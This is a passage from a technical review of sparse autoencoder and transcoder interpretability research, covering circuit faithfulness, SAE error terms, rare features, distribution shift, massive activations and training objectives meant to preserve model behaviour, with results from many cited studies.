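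The lower maximum in the third row is the most important result for substitution. Performance stays below its original level even when the circuit includes every feature in every SAE, so the limit comes from the SAEs themselves and not from a poor choice of features. Errors do more damage in the residual stream, probably because an SAE there replaces the output of all earlier layers.

The error nodes alone aren't enough for the task either. When Marks and colleagues removed a few important nodes from the model but kept every error node, performance disappeared. The features are necessary but not sufficient.

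The circuits that the researchers interpreted cover much less of the behaviour. To keep the number of nodes manageable, they studied a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one of 223 in Gemma-2-2B, both for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of the features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. Together they suggest a sensible procedure, but the circuits also include error nodes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the interpretable part depends on a remainder that people can't interpret.

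Small circuits also had uneven scores on other grammatical tasks. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examines sentences that initially lead readers to a wrong interpretation. One of its Gemma-2-2B circuits had a faithfulness of 0.07, while circuits in Pythia-70M scored far below or far above 1. Faithfulness close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

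Even when the graph as a whole is exact, its features may not explain the model's answer. David Udell applied a version of the method to GPT-2 Small and looked at the most influential feature just before the output for five prompts, such as "To be or not to be, that is the". He judged that the feature pointed to the model's top prediction in only two of the prompts, and the earlier features feeding into those two were mostly unclear. Five prompts are too few to show how often this happens.

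### Checking the result with another attribution method

Attribution patching can be inaccurate, so a poor ranking of nodes may have made the features look insufficient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more accurate way to rank nodes, called relevance patching. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient calculated by working backward from the output under special rules, such as treating attention weights as constants. On IOI prompts, relevance patching's estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of actual patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

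They then built circuits for three of the four agreement tasks in Pythia-70M, using Marks and colleagues' SAEs. Removing the residual-stream error nodes again did severe damage, and removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less. This makes it unlikely that the original ranking method caused the result, but it is not independent evidence about SAEs in general, because the model and SAEs were the same.

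### What the error terms contribute

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk and colleagues looked more closely at agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the residual-stream error nodes destroyed performance and did far more damage than removing the attention and MLP error nodes.

They also found that average faithfulness could be misleading. They calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt, which gives extreme values when the original model barely prefers either verb, so they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where its preference was strong. This lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half. Marks and colleagues' ratio of averages is less sensitive to extreme values, but it could still hide this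 kind of split.

The most influential error nodes were at the last token of prompts like "The girls that the assistants hate". They formed a chain through the middle layers, leading to a feature for plural subjects at layer 18. Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the model builds this feature up over several layers and that the SAEs miss the intermediate steps. If so, the error terms contain unfinished versions of a feature that a later SAE can represent.

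To test this, they removed the residual-stream error terms at the last token in all but the final two layers, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. With the error terms still removed, they then reset selected features to their strengths in the original model. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone was not enough. Restoring about 25 important features per layer at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between about 0.75 and 0.9. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 made little difference.

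Without the error terms, the model fails to compute a set of features around layer 18, and this failure causes most of the damage. Once those features are restored, the later layers can largely finish the task from the reconstruction. We can't tell from this experiment what the missing error terms contained, because restoring the features gives the model the result of the earlier computation. That would help whether the errors held unfinished features, ordinary features that the SAEs had failed to learn, or something else.

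The same study gives some of the best evidence on how errors accumulate. Removing the error terms from a few adjacent early or middle layers left faithfulness above 0.7. Removing them from layers 11 to 18 reduced it to about 0.3, which is what would result if each of the eight layers kept 86 percent. When the researchers extended the range upward from the first layer, faithfulness fell gradually, apart from a sharper drop at layer 18, and reached zero only when the range included late layers. The failure therefore comes mostly from many moderate losses adding up. Other parts of the model may have compensated for some of these losses, in which case the figures understate how much the individual error terms matter.

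A reader of the study suggested another explanation. Discarding the errors gives later layers a kind of activation that did not occur in training, which alone might make them malfunction. If so, the error terms need not contain any information about the subject and would matter only because they keep the activations within the normal range.

Kutsyk and colleagues replied that the error terms seem to carry information about the particular prompt. When they swapped the error terms between singular and plural prompts, the model moved toward the other verb form. The reader agreed that this weakened the objection but thought both effects could be present. One way to separate them would be to restore only the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and then only the rest, which may be noise that the SAE itself introduced.

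The best remedy depends on why removing error terms at many layers hurts task performance. If the SAEs lack features, larger or better-trained dictionaries might solve the problem. If the main cause is unfamiliar activations, it might help more to train each SAE with the others already in place, or to adapt the later layers to the reconstructions.

### Using fewer SAEs

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* avoids error nodes by using only four SAEs, all in the residual stream and about ten layers apart. Each one has to carry all the information that later layers need.

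The method also selects features by learning a mask, a set of switches with one for each feature at each token position, instead of scoring features one by one. Individual scoring can keep a feature at an early layer but leave out the later features that would pass its information on. Training adjusts all the switches together so that the circuit's logit difference matches the original model's, while a penalty keeps the number of active features low. The switches start out continuous and gradually become fully on or off. A feature that is off is set to its average strength at that position in the template.

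One circuit without error nodes reached 95 percent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. Learned masks gave higher faithfulness than integrated gradients for circuits of the same size on agreement, IOI and two Python tasks. The difference was greatest on a task where the model looks up a name in a dictionary of ages and must predict either the age or an error message. Integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the performance on that task.

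The dictionary circuit, which had no error nodes, also led to a correct prediction about a weakness in the full model. Its features mostly detected whether the requested name had appeared before, not whether it was a key in the dictionary. The researchers therefore wrote a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values, where looking up "Ethan" should cause an error. The unmodified model gave 66 percent probability to "1", the first digit of Ethan's age, and only 8 percent to the start of the error message.

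These scores don't measure how well the SAEs preserve behaviour when they are simply spliced in. The mask is trained on the task, so it can switch off features that would harm the answer, and the average strengths supply information about the template. Training might even select features that can do the task but that the model doesn't normally rely on. To check for this, the researchers removed the same random groups of 14 features from a 55-feature agreement circuit and from the full model. Performance fell by similar amounts in many cases, and removing all 55 features reduced the full model to chance. This suggests that the model does rely on these features for agreement, but agreement is only one task.

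With only four SAEs, the circuit also doesn't show how the roughly ten layers between two SAEs turn one set of features into the next. Another drawback appears on IOI, where the model can answer "Mary" only if each of the four SAEs has a feature that carries the name, even if the layers in between do nothing with it. The IOI circuit therefore needed many features, and the researchers included the task as a stress test because they expected their method to do poorly on it.

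### Using neurons instead

Another response is to use the MLP's own neurons instead of an SAE. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, but the MLP's sum is exact, so no error accumulates however many layers the circuit covers.

Neurons performed very poorly as a replacement in Marks and colleagues' experiments. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* attributes much of this to how neurons were defined. Earlier comparisons used the individual numbers in the MLP's output vector, after the model has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before this mixing made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

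Ranking the neurons by relevance patching closed the remaining gap between them and SAEs for MLP outputs. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four agreement tasks. The neurons matched the SAE circuits even though those circuits could include error nodes, which carry an uninterpreted remainder. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

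The researchers also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with clear descriptions, and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

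An exact circuit can still be hard to understand. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Even after narrowing the search to 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80 percent faithfulness. MLP neurons also don't explain how attention moves information between words, which is most of the mechanism in IOI. Li and Subramani also found that the important neurons differ a great deal from prompt to prompt.

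### Replacement models

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Leaving out constant terms, the predicted output at layer $\ell'$ is

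$$\hat y_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} f_\ell$$

where $f_\ell$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell$.

Researchers use transcoders to build two kinds of replacement model. A full replacement model replaces every MLP's output with the transcoders' prediction and discards the errors, so it is the transcoder equivalent of splicing in sparse autoencoders at every layer. A local replacement model is built for one prompt. It adds the errors back and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation from the original run, so it reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt.

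Without error terms at any layer, the features are not an adequate substitute for the MLPs. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the top token of Anthropic's 2025 replacement model matched the original's on only about 50 percent of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similar token accuracy of 59 percent for GPT-2 Small, with nearly 590,000 features across 12 layers. Some of the mismatches may be minor, because the top token can easily differ when several continuations are about equally likely.

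The number of layers matters for transcoders too. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests them in an image model. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced the MLPs in the last few layers, but fell when they replaced the MLPs in all layers and at all positions.

Researchers who use the local version need to measure how much influence passes through the error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes two scores. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. Higher is better, and the score is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the output that follows paths with no error nodes. One transcoder design in that study scored 0.889 for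 completeness but only 0.578 for replacement. The scores differ much as errors accumulate over layers. If a path has five steps and 88.9 percent of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, only about 56 percent avoids them along the whole path.

Error nodes absorb the transcoder's errors, so the local model stays exact even when the transcoder no longer fits the language model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows this by editing a fact in a language model without updating the transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore evaluates the behaviour of the whole replacement model separately from the accuracy of individual reconstructions, using KL divergence and top-token accuracy with the replacement running on its own.

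Goodfire tested its transcoders on the later-year task from the editing experiments, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". This is a good test because researchers had already traced much of the mechanism in GPT-2 Small to MLP neurons that favour years after the given one and suppress those before it. Goodfire selected the most influential features on this prompt, then examined their effects for about 100 different starting years.

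Many of the features were relevant, but the mechanism looked less tidy than the one in the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11, so it looked more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. One favoured even years after odd ones, and one fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Choosing features from a single prompt may have made the result look more irregular than it is.

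Goodfire ran this analysis on the local replacement model, which gives the original answer regardless of which features the transcoder has learned. The experiment therefore identifies features that contribute to choosing a later year, but it doesn't test whether GPT-2 Small could still pick one with those features alone.

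## Why reconstruction error costs some tasks more than others

The same amount of reconstruction error can badly hurt performance on one task and barely affect another. SAE training limits the size of the error, but the damage also depends on the error's direction, because later layers respond strongly to some changes in an activation and hardly at all to others. That direction depends on which features the SAE has failed to learn, how rare those features are, and how far a task's prompts differ from the training text. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from average output on ordinary text, so their effect on particular tasks is often still conjecture.

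### Length and direction

A splice subtracts the error term $e$ from the activation. If the error is small, the linear approximation behind attribution patching also estimates the effect on a task measure $m$, such as the logit difference:

$$m(a - e) - m(a) \approx -\,g \cdot e = -\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the measure with respect to the activation, and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and the error $e$. The reconstruction loss depends only on $\lVert e \rVert$, not on $\theta$ or on how sensitive the task is.

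The angle between the error and the gradient matters a great deal in a space with many dimensions. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. An error that points along the gradient therefore changes the measure about 28 times as much as a typical random error of the same length. If the aligned error lowered the logit difference by 2, the random one would typically change it by 0.07.

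Random errors also raise the logit difference on some prompts and lower it on others, so they largely cancel in the average. A missing feature causes a more consistent error. If an SAE has no feature for where the repeated name first appeared, the splice removes that signal on every prompt, and the logit difference falls on nearly all of them.

For KL divergence, the first-order term vanishes because KL is already at its minimum of zero when there is no error. The leading term is quadratic:

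$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predicted distribution is to changes in each direction. If the model were sensitive to only one direction, KL would be proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, and a fully aligned error would produce 768 times as much KL as a random error does on average. Real models are sensitive to many directions, so the true ratio is smaller.

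These linear estimates explain why errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm, but they don't predict very well how much harm a particular splice will do. SAE errors are often too large for a linear approximation to hold, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found almost no correlation between linear estimates and the actual effects of patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved the residual stream progressively further in a fixed direction. KL typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, so an error may do little harm until it passes a certain size.

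An SAE can do worse than another on a task even when its squared error is almost the same and its average KL is no worse. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* compares three pairs of SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. One SAE in each pair was trained with the ordinary loss, and the other with an extra term meant to keep more information available to linear readouts. Squared error differed by no more than 0.31 percent within each pair, and the SAEs with the extra term passed a test for doing no worse on average KL over natural text, but they did worse on IOI. When new readouts were fitted to the reconstructions, these SAEs preserved about two thirds of random readouts better, though in every group of tokens some readouts got better and others got worse.

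### SAE errors compared with random errors

How much a reconstruction changes a model's predictions depends on more than its distance from the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim tested this on GPT-2 Small with about 2 million tokens of web text. They replaced the residual stream at every token position with the reconstruction from Bloom's SAEs, then with a random point equally far from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions significantly more. This confirmed an earlier result that had puzzled researchers, some of whom called the SAE's errors pathological.

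The random points were too mild a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random displacement is spread evenly across all 768 dimensions. Most of the displacement is therefore in directions where activations vary little, and later layers may be insensitive to those directions.

Lee and Heimersheim built two more realistic comparisons. In one, they moved the activation along the difference between two real activations from other text. In the other, they used the difference between two random vectors drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations. At layer 6, a displacement of the second kind changed the predictions about as much as an SAE error of the same length. At other layers, the effects of both displacements were generally closer to the SAE error's effect than those of the original random points were, but the remaining gap varied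 considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

They deliberately avoided moving the activation directly toward another one, because that also subtracts part of the original, which does extra damage. An SAE that misses a feature also subtracts part of the original, so one could argue for including this comparison, which would make the SAE's errors look even milder.

SAE errors thus seem to be about as harmful as ordinary variation of the same size, at least at layer 6. They can still do damage, because the directions in which real activations differ probably carry information about the text. The experiment shows that an error's direction affects the average damage, but it measured only average KL on web text, so it can't establish whether direction explains why performance degrades more on some tasks than others.

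### Errors that persist in larger SAEs

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error has a regular structure. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted linear regressions to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. On held-out activations, the regressions explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the vector's squared length.

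The SAEs' errors are more likely to be predictable because the SAEs miss whole groups of directions than because they make all their features somewhat too weak. If the features were too weak, the errors would also be predictable, but the predicted part would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine close to 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues found that wider SAEs had less linearly predictable error when the number of active features was held roughly fixed. The remaining error, which they call nonlinear error, stayed about constant in the middle layers they studied most closely, though it seemed to fall somewhat at other layers. They suggest that the predictable part includes features that a larger SAE would learn, while the nonlinear part mostly doesn't contain such features.

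To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences fit the hypothesis but are too small to settle it. Searching the same dictionary more thoroughly for the best active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

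The nonlinear error contributes to the rise in cross-entropy when an SAE is spliced into the model. Engels and colleagues ran a version of the test suggested for the agreement experiments in the previous section. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they added one part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the rise this reversed. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size. If the nonlinear part stays constant as SAEs get wider, with the same number of active features, then its contribution to the rise will remain. This is a conjecture, and the test covered ordinary text rather than agreement or any other task.

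Tokens that were hard for smaller SAEs to reconstruct were also hard for larger ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. If a task depends on tokens that one SAE reconstructs poorly, a larger SAE will therefore probably also reconstruct them poorly relative to other tokens, even if its errors are smaller on all tokens.

### Rare features

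A feature's effect on the reconstruction loss depends on how often it is present. If it occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and contributes a vector of length $s$ each time, learning it perfectly lowers the mean squared error by about $p s^2$, assuming no other feature already covers it. Learning a feature present on 5 percent of tokens therefore lowers the error 5,000 times as much as learning an equally strong feature for a name that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. On an IOI prompt with that name, the model's answer may depend on the rare feature.

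Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strong this bias can be, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was present in between 0.0003 and 6 percent of examples, and each example contained about 20 features. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so each SAE had enough features to represent all the true ones.

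All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the other three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent. The features they found were almost all among the most frequent. The most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all the times a feature is present, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while recovering very few of the rare ones.

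Rarity wasn't the only problem. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but BatchTopK, another type of sparse autoencoder, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. A sparse autoencoder can therefore achieve good reconstruction with directions that match almost none of the true features.

Something similar may happen in language models. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs whose feature directions or encoder weights were kept at or near their random starting values explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained SAEs. They did about as well as the fully trained ones in tests of editing individual facts (0.73 vs. 0.72). An SAE with tens of thousands of directions can often combine even poorly learned ones into a close approximation of the model's activations.

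These results are only suggestive about task behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues counted a true feature as recovered if a single SAE direction came close to it. A spliced model can work without such a match, because several other features can together reproduce the missing direction, as the features for small groups of names seem to do in IOI. The synthetic data also has no later layers, so it can't show which missing features would change an answer. Still, the results show how an SAE can score well on average while representing common features much better than rare ones, which could help explain why some late layers fail on IOI.

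Even a rare feature that the SAE has learned may not be active when a task depends on it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this by measuring sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. In their main experiment, they trained TopK SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2, with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, the number of features the SAE may keep active.

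| Features kept ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare features | Examples with a nearly tied cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Reconstruction improved as sensitivity declined. In the largest dictionary, the mean squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as the number of active features, $k$, increased from 32 to 128. Dictionary size had little effect on sensitivity, so Huang and colleagues attribute the decline in sensitivity to $k$.

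Their explanation is that when many features score close to the TopK cutoff, a small change in wording can push one of them below it. The data fit this well, since 94.1 percent of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest above it.

This doesn't necessarily mean that raising $k$ makes any given feature less reliable, because a larger $k$ also admits weaker features that a smaller one would always exclude, and these naturally switch on and off. Features near the cutoff are usually weak, so losing one may change the reconstruction only slightly. Huang and colleagues measured whether features stayed active but did not test whether the model still gave the right answer.

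The study also uses a loose definition of "rare", which covers features active on between 0.5 and 5 percent of the sampled activations. It leaves out rarer features because there were too few examples of them. A feature for one particular name would usually fall below the 0.5 percent cutoff. An SAE might preserve a task for one wording of a prompt and lose it for another, but the study doesn't test this.

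### Text unlike the training data

In the extreme case, the SAE's training data never contains a feature that the task needs. Position is the clearest example. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token there. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* examines a first-layer SAE trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens. It had features for ranges of positions within that limit but none for later positions, and the paper attributes the SAE's poor performance on longer texts to these missing features.

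The cause is fairly certain in the first layer, because the input there is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. It is less clear how far the explanation extends to later layers, or to models that represent position differently. The explanation can't account for the failures on IOI, because those prompts are far shorter than 128 tokens.

The text used to train an SAE also matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studies the refusal direction, a direction in activation space associated with a chat model declining a harmful request. SAEs trained on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat's activations on web text couldn't reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features. SAEs trained on the same model's activations on chat data did better, and their features were also more useful for steering its refusals. Because the language model was the same, the training data is a likely cause of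 the difference. However, the test measures how well an SAE represents one direction, not whether the spliced model still refuses.

The largest drop in task performance comes from a model that takes both images and text. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT on a mixture of image and text tokens from captioned pictures, then tested the model with SAE reconstructions spliced in on three sets of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when only the image tokens were replaced, but replacing every token reduced it to near chance and left the model unable to give coherent responses.

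Rajaram and colleagues think the likely cause is a shift in the data, because the SAEs were trained mostly on captions with simple instructions and tested on complex multiple-choice questions. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The SAEs had only about five active features per token on average, which may be too few for a difficult question whatever text they were trained on. Errors at the image tokens may also have had little effect on the output. In a separate experiment, removing the image tokens' activations after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, apparently because the text tokens had already received the information. Three of the five SAEs were at layers 16, 20 and 24, so a small loss there doesn't prove that they represented images well. Training a second SAE on question-answering text, with the same number of active features,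 would better test the proposed cause.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a mathematical account of what such a shift does. On new text, a model's activations may be large in different directions from before, while the SAE's dictionary still favours the old ones. Let $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ be the projection onto the dictionary's $r$ main directions, and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ the projection onto the $r$ directions in which the new activations are largest on average. The distance between them is

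$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Write $L$ for the mean squared error left after a projection. Lim and colleagues prove that the extra error from using the old directions lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$:

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

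The $\lambda$ values are the mean squared sizes of the new activations along their $d$ principal directions, ordered from largest to smallest. The result requires $\lambda_r > \lambda_{r+1}$.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the new activations have a mean squared size of 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction, and the dictionary's single main direction is 30 degrees away from the first. Then $\Delta^2 = 2\sin^2 30^\circ = 0.5$, and both bounds equal $8/2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The best single direction would leave an error of 1, but the dictionary's direction leaves an error of 3.

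The theorem is about projections. An SAE is more complicated because it uses only a few of its features at a time and may fail to activate the right ones even if its directions still fit. But Lim and colleagues also tested a repair that rotates and refits the feature directions using unlabelled activations from the new text, leaving the encoder unchanged. The repair did at least as well as retraining the SAE on the new text, by their measures of how well the features account for the model's output, so misaligned directions are probably part of the problem. The theorem covers only squared error, so it can't be used to predict which tasks the model will do worse on.

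### Massive activations

The massive activations that can inflate variance explained are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often including the first. Because they are so large, a single direction, the first principal component, can account for nearly all the variance in the residual stream. Massive activations also help create attention sinks, which are tokens that heads attend to when no other token is more useful.

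A direction's share of the variance is a poor measure of its importance. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the first component accounted for about 97 percent of the variance, which leaves at most about 3 percent for the second. Fixing the first component at its average value raised the model's loss by 0.80 nats, and doing the same to the second raised it by 0.29 nats. The second component therefore had more than a third of the first's effect on loss, with less than a thirtieth of its variance.

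In GPT-2, the first component also carried little information about the particular text. Replacing it with its average for each token position raised the loss by only 0.004 nats. The model depends on a large value at certain positions, but that value hardly varies from one text to another.

Massive activations also use up the limited number of active features, leaving little room to represent anything else about the token. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with the first component.

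To measure the effect, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations without the first component, then added its exact value back to the reconstruction. They call this a bypass. The table compares the splice costs of SAEs with the bypass to those of ordinary TopK SAEs at each model's middle layer.

| Model | Variance in first component | Splice cost, ordinary (nats) | Splice cost, bypass (nats) | Reduction |
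|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

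The bypass helped every model, but it removed a large part of the damage from splicing only in Qwen. In the other eight models, at least 89 percent of the damage remained. Massive activations therefore distort variance explained much more than they account for this damage. The bypass has a small advantage because it carries one extra number per token. When Delisle and Tan retrained it with one fewer feature in four models, it kept 68 to 99 percent of its improvement in reconstructing the rest of the activation.

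How much this matters for a published SAE depends on how its developers prepared the activations. Leaving out the first component roughly doubles the unexplained share of variance in the median SAE from Google's Gemma Scope 2 and multiplies it by almost 100 in Qwen-Scope. Removing extremely large activations from the test data, as Qwen-Scope's developers did in training, lowers the Qwen-Scope factor to about 1.03. A low published error may therefore apply only to tokens with ordinary activations, but substituting the SAE at every position also replaces the extremely large ones.

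Delisle and Tan also edited features in the reconstructions to change the answers to IOI prompts. In GPT-2, changing five of the 50 features they ranked as most important succeeded on 0.4 percent of prompts with the ordinary SAEs and 9.9 percent with the bypass. But the rate rose to 12.3 percent when they kept the ordinary SAEs and excluded features aligned with the first component from the ranking. The reconstruction was the same, so that improvement came from choosing better features to edit. The edits are therefore not evidence that the bypass preserves IOI, and neither are the splicing results in the table, which are averages over Wikipedia text.

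## Training objectives meant to preserve behaviour

Ordinary SAE training penalises errors only by their size, so researchers have tried to preserve behaviour by changing the loss, the training text or the language model itself. Most of these changes reduce the average damage from splicing, but there is little evidence that they protect particular tasks. Of the methods below, only decoder-preserving SAEs have a published splice test on IOI, where they did slightly worse than ordinary SAEs.

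| Method | What changes | Circuit-level test in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAEs | the loss compares the model's outputs | none |
| KL fine-tuning | a short final stage adds the model's outputs to the loss | none |
| Adapting the model | the language model's weights change to suit a fixed SAE | none, though it includes general question sets |
| Decoder-preserving SAEs | the loss also counts damage to linear readouts | IOI |
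| Specialised SAEs | the training text comes from one subject | removing gender features from a classifier |
| FaithfulSAE | the model generates the training text | none |

### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, removed reconstruction error from the loss. They splice in the SAE at layer $\ell$, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and train the SAE to minimise

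$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \sum_j f_j$$

Here $y$ is the original model's prediction, $\hat y$ is the spliced model's, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The loss now penalises a reconstruction error only as much as it changes the prediction, so the SAE need not reconstruct anything that later layers don't use.

A second version also compares the activations at later layers. In a model with $L$ layers, its loss is

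$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

where $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation after layer $k$, $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the spliced model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Neither version penalises reconstruction error at the layer where the SAE sits.

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on about 410 million tokens of web text. The table compares three SAEs that increase the model's loss by similar amounts when spliced in at the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 Small.

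| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ("local") | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream-matched | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

When spliced into the model, the end-to-end SAE raised the average loss about as much as the ordinary one while using 60 percent fewer active features. With about 40 active features each, an ordinary SAE raised the loss by 0.228 and an end-to-end one by 0.099. A larger dictionary or twice as much training text didn't noticeably help the ordinary SAEs. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

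Under the new loss, a feature's value still grows with its frequency, so rare features remain at a disadvantage. The other factor is now the KL divergence that the feature's absence would cause, which replaces its squared length. This change favours features that are small but strongly affect the model's output.

One objection to this method comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Researchers had judged SAEs by how much the language model's loss rises when an SAE is spliced in, and this method trains the SAE on something very close to that measure. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

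Braun and colleagues' reply is a reasonable defence of the objective, but it doesn't restore the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued in ordinary training. A small increase in loss after substitution is weaker evidence about an SAE that was trained to achieve it. The reply also doesn't cover tasks that hardly occur in the training distribution, because Braun and colleagues define a feature's importance by the model's behaviour on that distribution.

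### The same output by a different route

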